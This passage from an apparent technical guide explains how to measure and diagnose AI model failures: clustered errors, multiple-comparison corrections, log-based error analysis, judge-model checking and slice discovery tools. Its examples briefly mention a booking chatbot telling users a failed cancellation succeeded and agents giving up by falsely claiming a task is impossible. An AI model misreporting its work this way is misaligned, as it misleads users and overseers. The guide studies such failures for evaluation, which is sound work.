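where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of runs and m is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs, with scores s and s′, that belong to the same question. If runs of the same question tend to agree, both brackets usually have the same sign, their product is positive and the error grows. If the runs are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

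In the example, the clustered error is 12.6 points, the same as if the developer had counted each question once. Even this error is unreliable with only ten questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered errors are also too small when data are scarce. Because each question either always or never failed, the developer can use the exact interval for two failures in ten, which runs from 2.5% to 56%.

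Real systems show the same effect. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) tested an Adobe system that searches product documentation on 739 questions, ten times each. The system found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page every time for 50.9% of the questions and never for 30.6%, so most questions gave the same result on every run. Treating the 7,390 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, while clustering them by question gives about 1.7. A developer who wants to know about a kind of input therefore usually learns more by using extra runs on new questions than by repeating old ones.

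### When the developer has searched many kinds

Suppose the developer now asks each question only once, and the chatbot fails on 18 of 100 questions about recently approved drugs and 80 of 1,000 other questions. The failure rates are 18% and 8%. If both kinds of question had the overall failure rate of 8.9%, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.089 × 0.911 × (1/100 + 1/1,000)), or about 3 percentage points. The difference of 10 points is 3.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives about 0.0025.

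These data would be strong evidence if a user's report had led the developer to choose recently approved drugs before seeing the results. They are much weaker evidence if the developer compared 200 kinds of question, by topic, length, language and so on, and picked the one that looked worst. Even if no kind were really worse than the rest, about ten would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the comparisons were independent, 18% of such searches would produce at least one p-value of 0.001 or lower.

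The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 200 kinds, the threshold is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, and the result for recently approved drugs doesn't meet it. The fault may still be real, because the correction is strict and misses many real differences. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the kinds that the developer flags. Neither method helps if the developer doesn't know how many comparisons were made. This happens when someone reads through the failures, notices that many concern new drugs and then tests that idea on the same data, because reading through the failures was an informal search over many kinds.

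Fresh data avoid the problem. The developer writes down what counts as a question about a recently approved drug, then collects 100 new ones and 1,000 other questions, none of them used in the search. This leaves one comparison, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies. If 16 of the 100 and 82 of the 1,000 fail, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.015, which is good evidence that the model does worse on questions about recently approved drugs. If nine of the 100 and 81 of the 1,000 fail, the original gap was probably luck. Real gaps often shrink on fresh data too, because the kinds of question picked out by a search tend to be ones that chance made look worse.

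*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) recommends the same separation for the automatic searches described in a later section. The searches can propose kinds of failure, but separate data should confirm them. The new sample also has to be large enough. In a demonstration from *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), none of the proposed improvements to a model passed on held-out data, where their p-values ranged from 0.13 to 1.0. On a larger problem, with about 720 held-out examples per proposal, the procedure confirmed all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

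### When one failure is enough to act

Waiting for more evidence after one failure is sometimes a mistake. A hospital may require that its chatbot never show one patient's record to another patient. One verified case breaks that rule, whatever the failure rate, and the hospital can switch the feature off the same day.

Severe harm can justify the same response even where no absolute rule applies. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers. Fifty test runs would have only a 0.5% chance of revealing this, yet a service that gives a million answers a day would give about 100 dangerous ones. Nayak (2010) makes a similar argument for medicine in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*. Doctors sometimes learn of a rare harm only through individual case reports, because a study would need more than 3,000 patients to detect an event that affects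 fewer than one in 1,000.

One failure can also be enough when it exposes a deterministic bug, which has the same effect whenever its conditions hold. Suppose a model invents a citation, the log shows that the harness deleted the search results, and the code deletes any results above a certain length. The developer can conclude without statistics that every set of results above that length will be deleted, and can fix the code at once.

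The model may still invent citations after that fix, because it might have ignored the search results even if it had received them. A decision to act can rest on a judgment about the rule, the harm or the code, but identifying the cause of a failure requires evidence about what would have happened without it. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* gives an example from a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug. Investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to it, but three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

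The World Health Organization therefore sets a high standard for calling a drug the "certain" cause of one patient's reaction. *Natural and iatrogenic ocular manifestations of rheumatoid arthritis* summarises the criteria. The timing must be plausible, no other disease or drug may explain the reaction, and the patient must respond as expected when the drug is withdrawn. If necessary, doctors give the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. They can rarely justify this after a serious reaction, but a developer can put the deleted search results back into a saved prompt, remove them again and count the invented citations each time.

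## Collecting failures and sorting them into kinds

Finding the cause of one failure can take days, so a developer with thousands of logged conversations has to choose which failures to investigate. *Error analysis* means reading failures, grouping them into kinds and counting each kind. It gives the developer a short list of problems, such as "books the wrong date", with an idea of how common and harmful each one is.

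### Reading, grouping and counting

The method comes from qualitative research, where social scientists use it to find themes in interviews and other texts. Husain and Shankar (2025) adapt it to AI products in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*.

The developer first collects logs from different users and tasks, then reads each one and notes anything that went wrong from the user's point of view. Qualitative researchers call this *open coding*, because the reader has no fixed list of categories. A specific note ("said the cancellation went through, but the tool had returned an error") is more useful than a general one ("hallucination"), because the developer can group it in several ways later.

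Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in each log, because early errors often cause later ones. For example, if an assistant searches for the wrong date, every price it quotes will be wrong too. But noting only the first failure misses later ones with separate causes, so a developer with enough time can record every independent failure.

Next, the developer groups similar notes into kinds and then counts the failures of each kind. This step is called *axial coding*, and the resulting list is a *failure taxonomy*. The developer keeps reading until new logs no longer add kinds or change the existing ones, a point researchers call *saturation*.

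*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends starting with about 100 varied logs and reading at least the first 30 without a model's suggestions. After that, a model can search the remaining logs for similar failures, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the developer later wants a model to detect one kind of failure, they should label 100 to 200 examples for that kind.

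These numbers are rules of thumb from practice. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, acknowledges that much of what the field knows about reading logs comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. Developers can also reach saturation without having seen every kind of failure. By the rule of three, if 30 logs in a row reveal nothing new, unseen kinds could still affect about 10% of sessions.

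### An example with 100 logs

Suppose a travel company's chatbot handles hotel searches, new bookings, cancellations and questions about refund rules. The developer reads 25 logs of each and finds a failure in 26 of the 100. Their notes include:

- "Wanted a hotel that takes dogs. Two of the five results don't."
- "Asked how many guests, but the user had already said two adults."
- "User said 'next Friday' and meant the following week. Booked this week."
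- "Cancellation tool returned an error. Told the user it was cancelled."
- "Said refunds take 5 days. The policy says 14."

The notes fall into five kinds. Half of all sessions are searches, 30% are new bookings, and cancellations and refund questions make up 10% each. The developer uses these shares to convert the counts into cases per 1,000 sessions and then guesses what an average case costs the company and the user.

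| Kind of failure | Logs in the sample | Cases per 1,000 sessions | Cost per case | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a search requirement | 8 of 25 searches | 160 | $0.50 | $80 |
| Repeats a question | 6 of 25 bookings | 72 | $0.25 | $18 |
| Confirms a cancellation that failed | 5 of 25 cancellations | 20 | $150 | $3,000 |
| Misstates a refund rule | 4 of 25 refund questions | 16 | $30 | $480 |
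| Books the wrong date | 3 of 25 bookings | 36 | $40 | $1,440 |

If the developer went by frequency alone, they would start with ignored search requirements. Once they include severity, false confirmations come first and wrong dates second, although wrong dates were the rarest kind in the sample.

The ranking of false confirmations and wrong dates is uncertain because the counts are small. The exact 95% interval for five failures in 25 logs is 7% to 41%, so false confirmations could cost between about $1,000 and $6,100 per 1,000 sessions. For wrong dates, the range is about $300 to $3,700. The developer can be more confident that both matter more than repeated questions. The calculation leaves out failures that the developer should act on after a single case, such as showing one customer another's passport details.

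### Why the developer also needs successes

The developer in the example could calculate failure rates because they had also read 74 logs without a failure. If they had collected only 26 complaints, they wouldn't know whether these came from 100 sessions or 100,000.

Failures also need to be compared with successes. Suppose 18 of the 26 failures happened on phones, but so did 51 of the 74 successful sessions. About 26% of phone sessions and about 26% of computer sessions failed, so the device probably doesn't matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends first comparing how often a label appears among successes and failures. If a label meant to mark mistakes is more common among successes, its definition may be wrong.

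The successes have to come from the same source as the failures. If the failures are customer complaints and the successes are the company's own test conversations, any difference between them may be due to the source. Complaints would also miss many false confirmations, since a customer who wrongly believes their booking is cancelled has no reason to complain until the hotel charges them.

Even a carefully chosen sample can give misleading totals. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at logs of different lengths, sessions that reached a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and extra examples of rare but important situations. This helps developers discover more kinds of failure, but it also makes rare situations look more common than they are. In the booking example, false confirmations appear in 5% of the sample but only 2% of real sessions. The developer could correct for this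 because they knew each task's share of the traffic. They can't make this correction when a model picked the logs for their similarity to earlier failures, so they need a separate random sample to estimate rates.

### Symptoms, disagreements and changing standards

The kinds in a taxonomy usually describe symptoms. If the harness deletes early messages in long conversations, the booking assistant may repeat questions and ignore search requirements, and the developer will count one fault as two kinds of failure. One kind can also cover several faults. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long" as "login issues", although they need different fixes.

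People also disagree about which kind a failure belongs to, or whether it is a failure at all. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 20 of 100 logs as failures and agree on 88 of the 100. If each had marked 20 logs at random, they would have agreed on 68% of the logs on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63, compared with a raw agreement of 0.88.

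In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) classified coding tools' failures on 150 software problems, which took about 720 person-hours. Two people labelled each case, with agreement values between 0.72 and 0.77. When a pair still disagreed, which happened in less than 8% of cases, a larger group decided. Husain and Shankar prefer to have one expert in the product's field decide. This is faster and more consistent, but nobody else will catch what that person overlooks.

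One person's standards can also change during the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs and found that they refined their criteria as they went, sometimes changing earlier grades. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. People work out the criteria they need for grading partly by doing the grading. A developer who decides at log 60 that repeated questions are failures has to reread the first 59 logs, or the count of failures may be too low.

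### Classifying 243 failed coding attempts by hand

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed example of manual classification. A GitHub issue is a report of a bug or a request for a change in a software project. The researchers gave 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model tried each issue three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed the project's tests.

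Three of the researchers independently examined the failures and settled disagreements by discussion. They compared the model's code with the human developers' fix and, where that wasn't enough, rebuilt the old version of the project. They then used the log to find the earliest step that led away from a correct repair. If the code had passed the model's own test but not the official one, they inspected the official test too. They gave each attempt one label, for the earliest breakdown that could explain the failure.

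| Where the attempt broke down | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Finding all the code to change | 17 | 7% |
| Working out the repair | 90 | 37% |
| Carrying out the edit | 4 | 2% |
| Meeting the tests' requirements | 61 | 25% |

In 40 of the 61 attempts in the last row, the researchers judged the repair plausible and blamed the test. In one, a model stored the maximum length of a form field as text instead of a number. The resulting web page was identical, but the test accepted only a number. When the researchers added a warning about data types to the prompt, Gemini went from failing this issue every time to solving it every time.

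Kirgis and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of airline booking agents, where 25 of the 50 tasks had contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. Developers should therefore check that a failure is real before they look for a fault in the model.

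In the coding study, hints in the issue or old comments in the code misled each of the three models nine times. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a shared weakness, but the counts would be the same if every model had failed all three attempts at the same three issues. The 27 failures may therefore be evidence about only three issues. The researchers also classified only failures, so the table can't show how often a model misunderstands part of a problem and still succeeds.

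The choice of categories also affects the results. Liu and colleagues studied older tools on the same test set and found errors in locating the code in 51% of one tool's failed issues, compared with 7% in the newer study by Jiang and colleagues. Better models may explain much of this difference. However, Liu and colleagues allowed several labels per case, and they counted some cases in which a tool followed a bad suggestion as errors in locating the code, while Jiang and colleagues counted such cases as errors of understanding.

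### What a model can add

Few companies can spend hundreds of hours on one taxonomy, so developers increasingly give part of the work to a model. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from IBM that automates most of this work. A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's outputs, critiques and scores each answer. The tool then condenses the critiques into a list of recurring issues, links each critique to the issues it mentions and counts how often each issue appears. Users can click on an issue to see the answers with that issue.

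The counts depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With general instructions, the judge found issues in 48% of the answers that Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, gave to technical support questions. With criteria for that type of task, it found issues in 82%. A developer couldn't rely on either figure as a failure rate without checking the judge against human labels. The tool can also show that many answers contain false statements, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a gap in the model's knowledge, a failed search or faulty reasoning.

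In a user study, 12 practitioners and researchers explored the tool's results on three datasets and rated the tool on a five-point scale. Three quarters of them normally inspected errors by hand. The average rating was 4.33 for usefulness in detecting errors, 4.25 for both saving time and improving on their current methods, and 4.16 for identifying common failures at scale. Trustworthiness scored lowest, at 3.83. Some participants found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were most serious, and participants asked for severity ratings.

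The study had no comparison group and measured opinions, so it doesn't show that people found more faults or worked faster with the tool. Another experiment suggests that such opinions can be wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotations by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. They often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The model also scored better when graded against their labels than against labels from people who worked unaided.

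This supports the advice to read the first 30 logs alone. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), qualitative researchers give another reason: people who skip open coding never become familiar with their data.

A later version of IBM's tool analyses agents' logs. In *Agentic CLEAR* (2026), Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer compared its findings with human labels on 117 logs. They used the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the tool finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. With all labels pooled, the tool scored 0.497 with GPT-5 as the judge, barely better than the 0.459 they got by predicting the four most common kinds of error for every log. When they gave each kind equal weight, the tool scored 0.459 and the simple method 0.199. The tool's main advantage was therefore finding the less common kinds.

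The judge did worse on customer service tasks where the agent should refuse a request. It wrote its criteria from the request alone, so it rewarded agents for granting the request. Using a stronger model as the judge may reduce other kinds of mistakes, but no judge can reliably apply a policy it hasn't seen.

Recent models still need checking. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a study of 200 logs in which GPT-6 Astra reviewed automatically assigned labels. It changed 9.5% of them, and 3,065 of the 3,128 changes were from the same category to the same other category. Such errors don't cancel out, so they would have distorted the counts. People then checked 300 of the final labels without seeing the automatic ones.

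### Checking a judge model

Once the developer has a taxonomy, they may want to track each kind of failure across all their traffic. Husain and Shankar recommend using ordinary code for failures that a fixed rule can detect, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments, and a judge model for failures that take judgment to detect.

They suggest dividing the 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind into three sets. The first, with 10% to 20% of the examples, can supply samples for the judge's prompt. The developer uses the second, with 40% to 45%, to improve the prompt, and keeps the rest for one final test. The second and third sets should each contain at least 30 passes and 30 failures if possible. Meeting that minimum requires at least 134 labels for each kind, so 100 won't be enough.

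The labelled examples should include logs the judge didn't flag, since otherwise the developer can't tell how many failures the judge misses. To find cases where agents had refused a task, Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but many refusals didn't contain them. They then used a judge model, which agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time. While reviewing its results, they noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was impossible, so they widened their definition of a refusal and ran the judge again.

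High agreement on a labelled set doesn't guarantee accurate counts. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that a model assigned several labels more often than the researchers expected from their hand-labelled examples. One common mistake was to label passages as applying a criterion when they only discussed it.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bookings with the wrong date and 10% of correct bookings. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 90% of its flags are right. If only 5% of real bookings have the wrong date, then out of every 1,000 bookings the judge will flag 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. Only about a third of its flags are right, and the measured failure rate is 14% instead of 5%.

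The developer can correct the total with a simple formula:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. But if the developer estimated the false alarm rate from 50 correct bookings, five of which the judge wrongly flagged, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 3% to 22%. Wrong dates could then affect anywhere from 0% to about 12% of bookings. To measure a rare failure with a judge, the developer needs far more than 50 labelled successes.

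## Finding the groups of inputs on which a model fails

The hand-made categories in the previous section group failures by what went wrong in the output. A developer can also group the inputs to learn which kinds the model handles badly. A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a describable property. *Slice discovery* methods take a set of inputs, the correct answers and the model's answers, and search for slices with unusually many errors.

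A model can have high average accuracy and still fail often on one group of inputs, called a slice. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and is right on 9,200 of them (92%). In 500 of the images, the patient has a collapsed lung but no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The classifier is right on only 300 of these (60%), compared with 8,900 of the other 9,500 (93.7%). The slice makes up 5% of the images but contains a quarter of the errors. Raising its accuracy to the level of the rest would improve overall accuracy by less than two points, so the problem is hard to see in the average.

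The example is based on a real problem. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained to detect collapsed lungs have relied on the presence of a drain, and so often failed on patients without one. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for these patients.

### Searching combinations of known attributes

If each input comes with recorded attributes, such as a patient's age and sex, a program can compare error rates for every value and combination of values. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 attributes of five values each, there are 100 single values, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples.

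Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced an early method, Slice Finder, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured its *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The model scored 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

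Slice Finder compares each slice with all the examples outside it and applies two tests:

t = (L₁ − L₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

effect size = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

L₁, v₁ and n₁ are the average loss, the variance of the losses and the number of examples inside the slice, and L₂, v₂ and n₂ are the same quantities outside it. The t value shows whether the difference between L₁ and L₂ could easily be due to chance. It grows with the amount of data, so in a large dataset even a trivial difference can pass this test. The effect size doesn't, so it filters out trivial differences. In the census data, people in professional occupations had a higher loss than men (0.45 compared with 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 compared with 0.28). This is because the slice of men was compared with women, on whom the model did well, while people outside the professional occupations also had a fairly high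 loss.

The program starts with single conditions and adds more only when necessary, because developers can act more easily on short descriptions. It also corrects for the number of slices it has searched.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this preference can hide the worst slices. Once a broad slice qualifies, Slice Finder doesn't report narrower ones inside it, even if their error rates are much higher. SliceLine instead gives every slice a score:

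score = w × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) × (number of examples / slice size − 1)

The weight w sets how much the error rate counts relative to the slice's size. In the X-ray example, the slice's error rate is five times the overall rate (40% compared with 8%), and the whole dataset is 20 times the size of the slice. With w = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 19, or 2.85. With w = 0.8, the score is −0.6, and SliceLine would leave the slice out because it reports only slices with positive scores. With w = 0.5, no slice can score above zero, because a slice can't contain more errors than the whole dataset.

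SliceLine finds the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice can never add examples or errors to it, so the program can calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach and skip all the narrower slices if that score is too low. Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the method ignores small slices (by default, those with fewer than 32 examples or less than 1% of the data) and a person inspects the results. These are weak safeguards when the program has compared 150,000 combinations.

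Later work brought significance tests back and extended the search to images. *AutoSlicer* (2022) tests each slice for significance and can subdivide the slices with the lowest p-values first. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine's search to attributes of images, such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of tags that a model has assigned to the images. All of these methods can find a slice only if a person or a model has recorded the attribute that defines it.

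### Clustering inputs together with their errors

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs no recorded attributes. It starts from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a network that gives matching images and text similar embeddings, so a photograph of a snowy street gets an embedding close to that of the phrase "a snowy street".

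If Domino grouped the embeddings alone, it would put similar images together whether or not the classifier got them right. It therefore fits an *error-aware mixture model*, which assumes that every example belongs to one of a fixed number of slices. Each slice has its own normal distribution of embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The method chooses these distributions to maximise

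Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its correct label, ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction and j a slice. The program alternates between estimating which slice each example belongs to and updating the distributions to fit. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embeddings.

Suppose a classifier misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and the image could belong to either of two slices of equal size. In each slice, 90% of the images show a collapsed lung. The classifier predicts "healthy" for 10% of slice A and 80% of slice B, but the image's embedding fits A twice as well as B. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, and the image belongs to A with a probability of 67%. With γ = 1, the labels and predictions count too. The weights are then 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for A and 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for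 B, so the image belongs to B, where the classifier misses most collapsed lungs, with a probability of 80%.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the description might just repeat the class name. Domino then compares the difference with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the phrase with the largest dot product.

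Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known bad slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. Finding nothing with such a tool is therefore weak evidence that no bad slice exists.

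### Newer methods for images

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, so they may mention things the classifier under test ignores. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this by using a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts concepts, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the label when changed, clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that contribute most to placing images in it.

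*Precision at 10* is the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the known bad slice. On four datasets, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on this measure and Domino between 0.41 and 0.86 when both examined the same kind of concept bottleneck model. CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and good concept labels. Most developers would therefore have to train a separate model, which may not fail for the same reasons as the one in their product.

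In the Waterbirds dataset, the background alone didn't explain the classifier's failures. Land birds usually appear on land in the training images and water birds on water, and researchers usually describe one of the bad slices as "land birds on water". But the classifier got about 80% of those birds right. In one slice of the errors, it had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds.

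*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order and starts with descriptions. The method, developed at Apple, is for models that locate objects in pictures. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and captions of the actual images supply more. A second model, which handles both images and text, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and the results were inconclusive for cars mostly hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

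GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. A language model rated 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices relevant to a known problem, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. The same model had proposed conditions for GH-ESD, so its ratings may be biased towards its own proposals. Unlike tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden", a sentence can specify that a person is standing in front of the bicycle.

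Two other features of the study probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers removed every error outside the slices they had defined, so random errors could not affect the results as they would in practice. GH-ESD also searches for the steepest trend in any part of the data, and will sometimes find one by chance. A stricter version based on rank correlations did about as well, which partly addresses the second concern.

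### Searching for failures in language models

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single error by GPT-5, which said that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A developer could test this idea by asking about a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, and GPT-5 got that direction wrong too. In *active slice discovery*, a program picks examples that may belong to the same slice (a group of inputs on which the model fails), a person says whether they do, and the program uses the answers to pick the next ones.

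One experiment tested the approach on online comments, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as input to a small classifier that predicts whether a comment belongs to a slice. Asking a person to label the comments on which the classifier was least certain worked best. For a slice called "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. That accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, since a classifier that always predicts "no" is 80% accurate if 80% of comments lie outside the slice. The slices were also categories that already existed in the dataset, so the experiment shows how few labels a person must provide to mark out a known slice, but not whether the method would discover an unknown one.

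ProbeLLM, from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, writes new questions instead of searching a fixed set. It starts from questions in existing tests and builds a tree in which each new question develops an earlier one. A "macro" step moves to a topic the search has neglected, while a "micro" step makes a small change to the current question, such as replacing a name. To choose which question to develop next, the program calculates

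f + β × √(ln N / n)

where f is the share of the question's earlier variants that the model failed, n is how often the program has developed that question, N is the same count for its parent in the tree, and β sets how strongly the program favours questions it has rarely tried. Suppose β is 0.5 and N is 12. A question with six failures in ten variants scores 0.85, and one with one failure in two variants scores 1.06. The program develops the second question, because two variants say little about its real failure rate.

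The model that writes the questions can run Python code and search the web to check the reference answers. After searching for failures, ProbeLLM computes an embedding for each one from the question and a description of the error, so that it groups failures by how the tested model went wrong as well as by topic. A language model then describes each cluster after reading a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, which are paired with the most similar questions that the tested model got right. These successes help it avoid describing the cluster too broadly. One of the resulting descriptions is of a database design error in which a model created a separate table for authors but left the author's name in the table of books, so that correcting the name in one table would not change it in the other.

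ProbeLLM tested 12 models, starting from five standard benchmarks. The models failed 31% to 90% of the questions it generated, depending on the model and the benchmark. Because ProbeLLM is built to expose weaknesses, these figures don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. For Llama-3.1-8B, it found 19 clusters with an average of 13 failures each, while the failures from the existing benchmarks formed four clusters of about 60. Across five models, 32% to 51% of the failures didn't fit into any cluster.

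Wrong reference answers can also cause correct answers to be counted as failures. Five annotators checked a sample of the reference answers and rated 93.6% correct. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions on average. If the other 6.4% of reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would be correct answers.

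### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice discovery tool helps only if the developer correctly identifies what the examples in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience could do this. The students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of image on which an object-detection model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know which were which.

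The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
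| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students also often disagreed about how to describe a group. Three students saw each group from the two tools. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and each gave a different description for 30%.

Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to get a correct description. When at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two tools.

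A coherent group of images can be a false lead because of how these tools select images. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of the photographs that contain it, whether or not the broccoli is on a pizza. In 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, it misses the broccoli in about 60. A tool that looks for similar images with many errors may show the developer 20 of the 200, including 16 misses. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the model does worse when broccoli is on pizza, since all 20 images show a pizza and the model failed on 80% of them. The error rate is that high because the tool picked those images partly for the model's failures on them.

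Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for counterexamples, such as photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model gets right. Several students asked to see more images so that they could check their own descriptions.

The study was small and used one image model, so its percentages may not apply to current tools. More recent evaluations mostly use an easier test. In the audit of ProbeLLM, annotators spotted a failure from another cluster 93% of the time and rated the cluster descriptions 4.3 out of 5 on average for faithfulness to the examples. These results show that the clusters are coherent and the descriptions match them. Johnson and colleagues found that this is not enough, because a description also has to predict failures on new inputs.

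### Testing a slice with controlled inputs

Fresh examples can confirm that a model does worse on a slice, but the inputs in a slice usually share several properties. To find out which one matters, the developer can write *minimal pairs*, pairs of inputs that differ in only one property. The matched car-wash questions in an earlier section, where a couch became a lamp, are an example. ProbeLLM's pairs of failures and similar successes are a useful starting point, but the two inputs in a pair may differ in several properties.

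CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, organises inputs into three kinds of behavioural test. A *minimum functionality test* checks one ability with many simple inputs, often made from a template. An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, and a *directional expectation test* changes it in a way that should affect the answer predictably. For a chatbot that invents citations, an invariance test could check that replacing one drug's name with another's doesn't make invented citations more likely, and a directional expectation test could check that adding a relevant article to the prompt makes them less likely.

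Suppose a slice discovery tool reports that this chatbot does badly on questions about recently approved drugs. The developer confirms this on fresh data, where the chatbot invents a citation for 16 of 100 questions about new drugs and 82 of 1,000 other questions. The developer then notices that the search tool often found nothing for the new drugs, and divides the same questions by whether the search found anything.

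| | Search found articles | Search found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recently approved drugs | 4 of 69 failed (6%) | 12 of 31 failed (39%) |
| Other questions | 46 of 909 failed (5%) | 36 of 91 failed (40%) |

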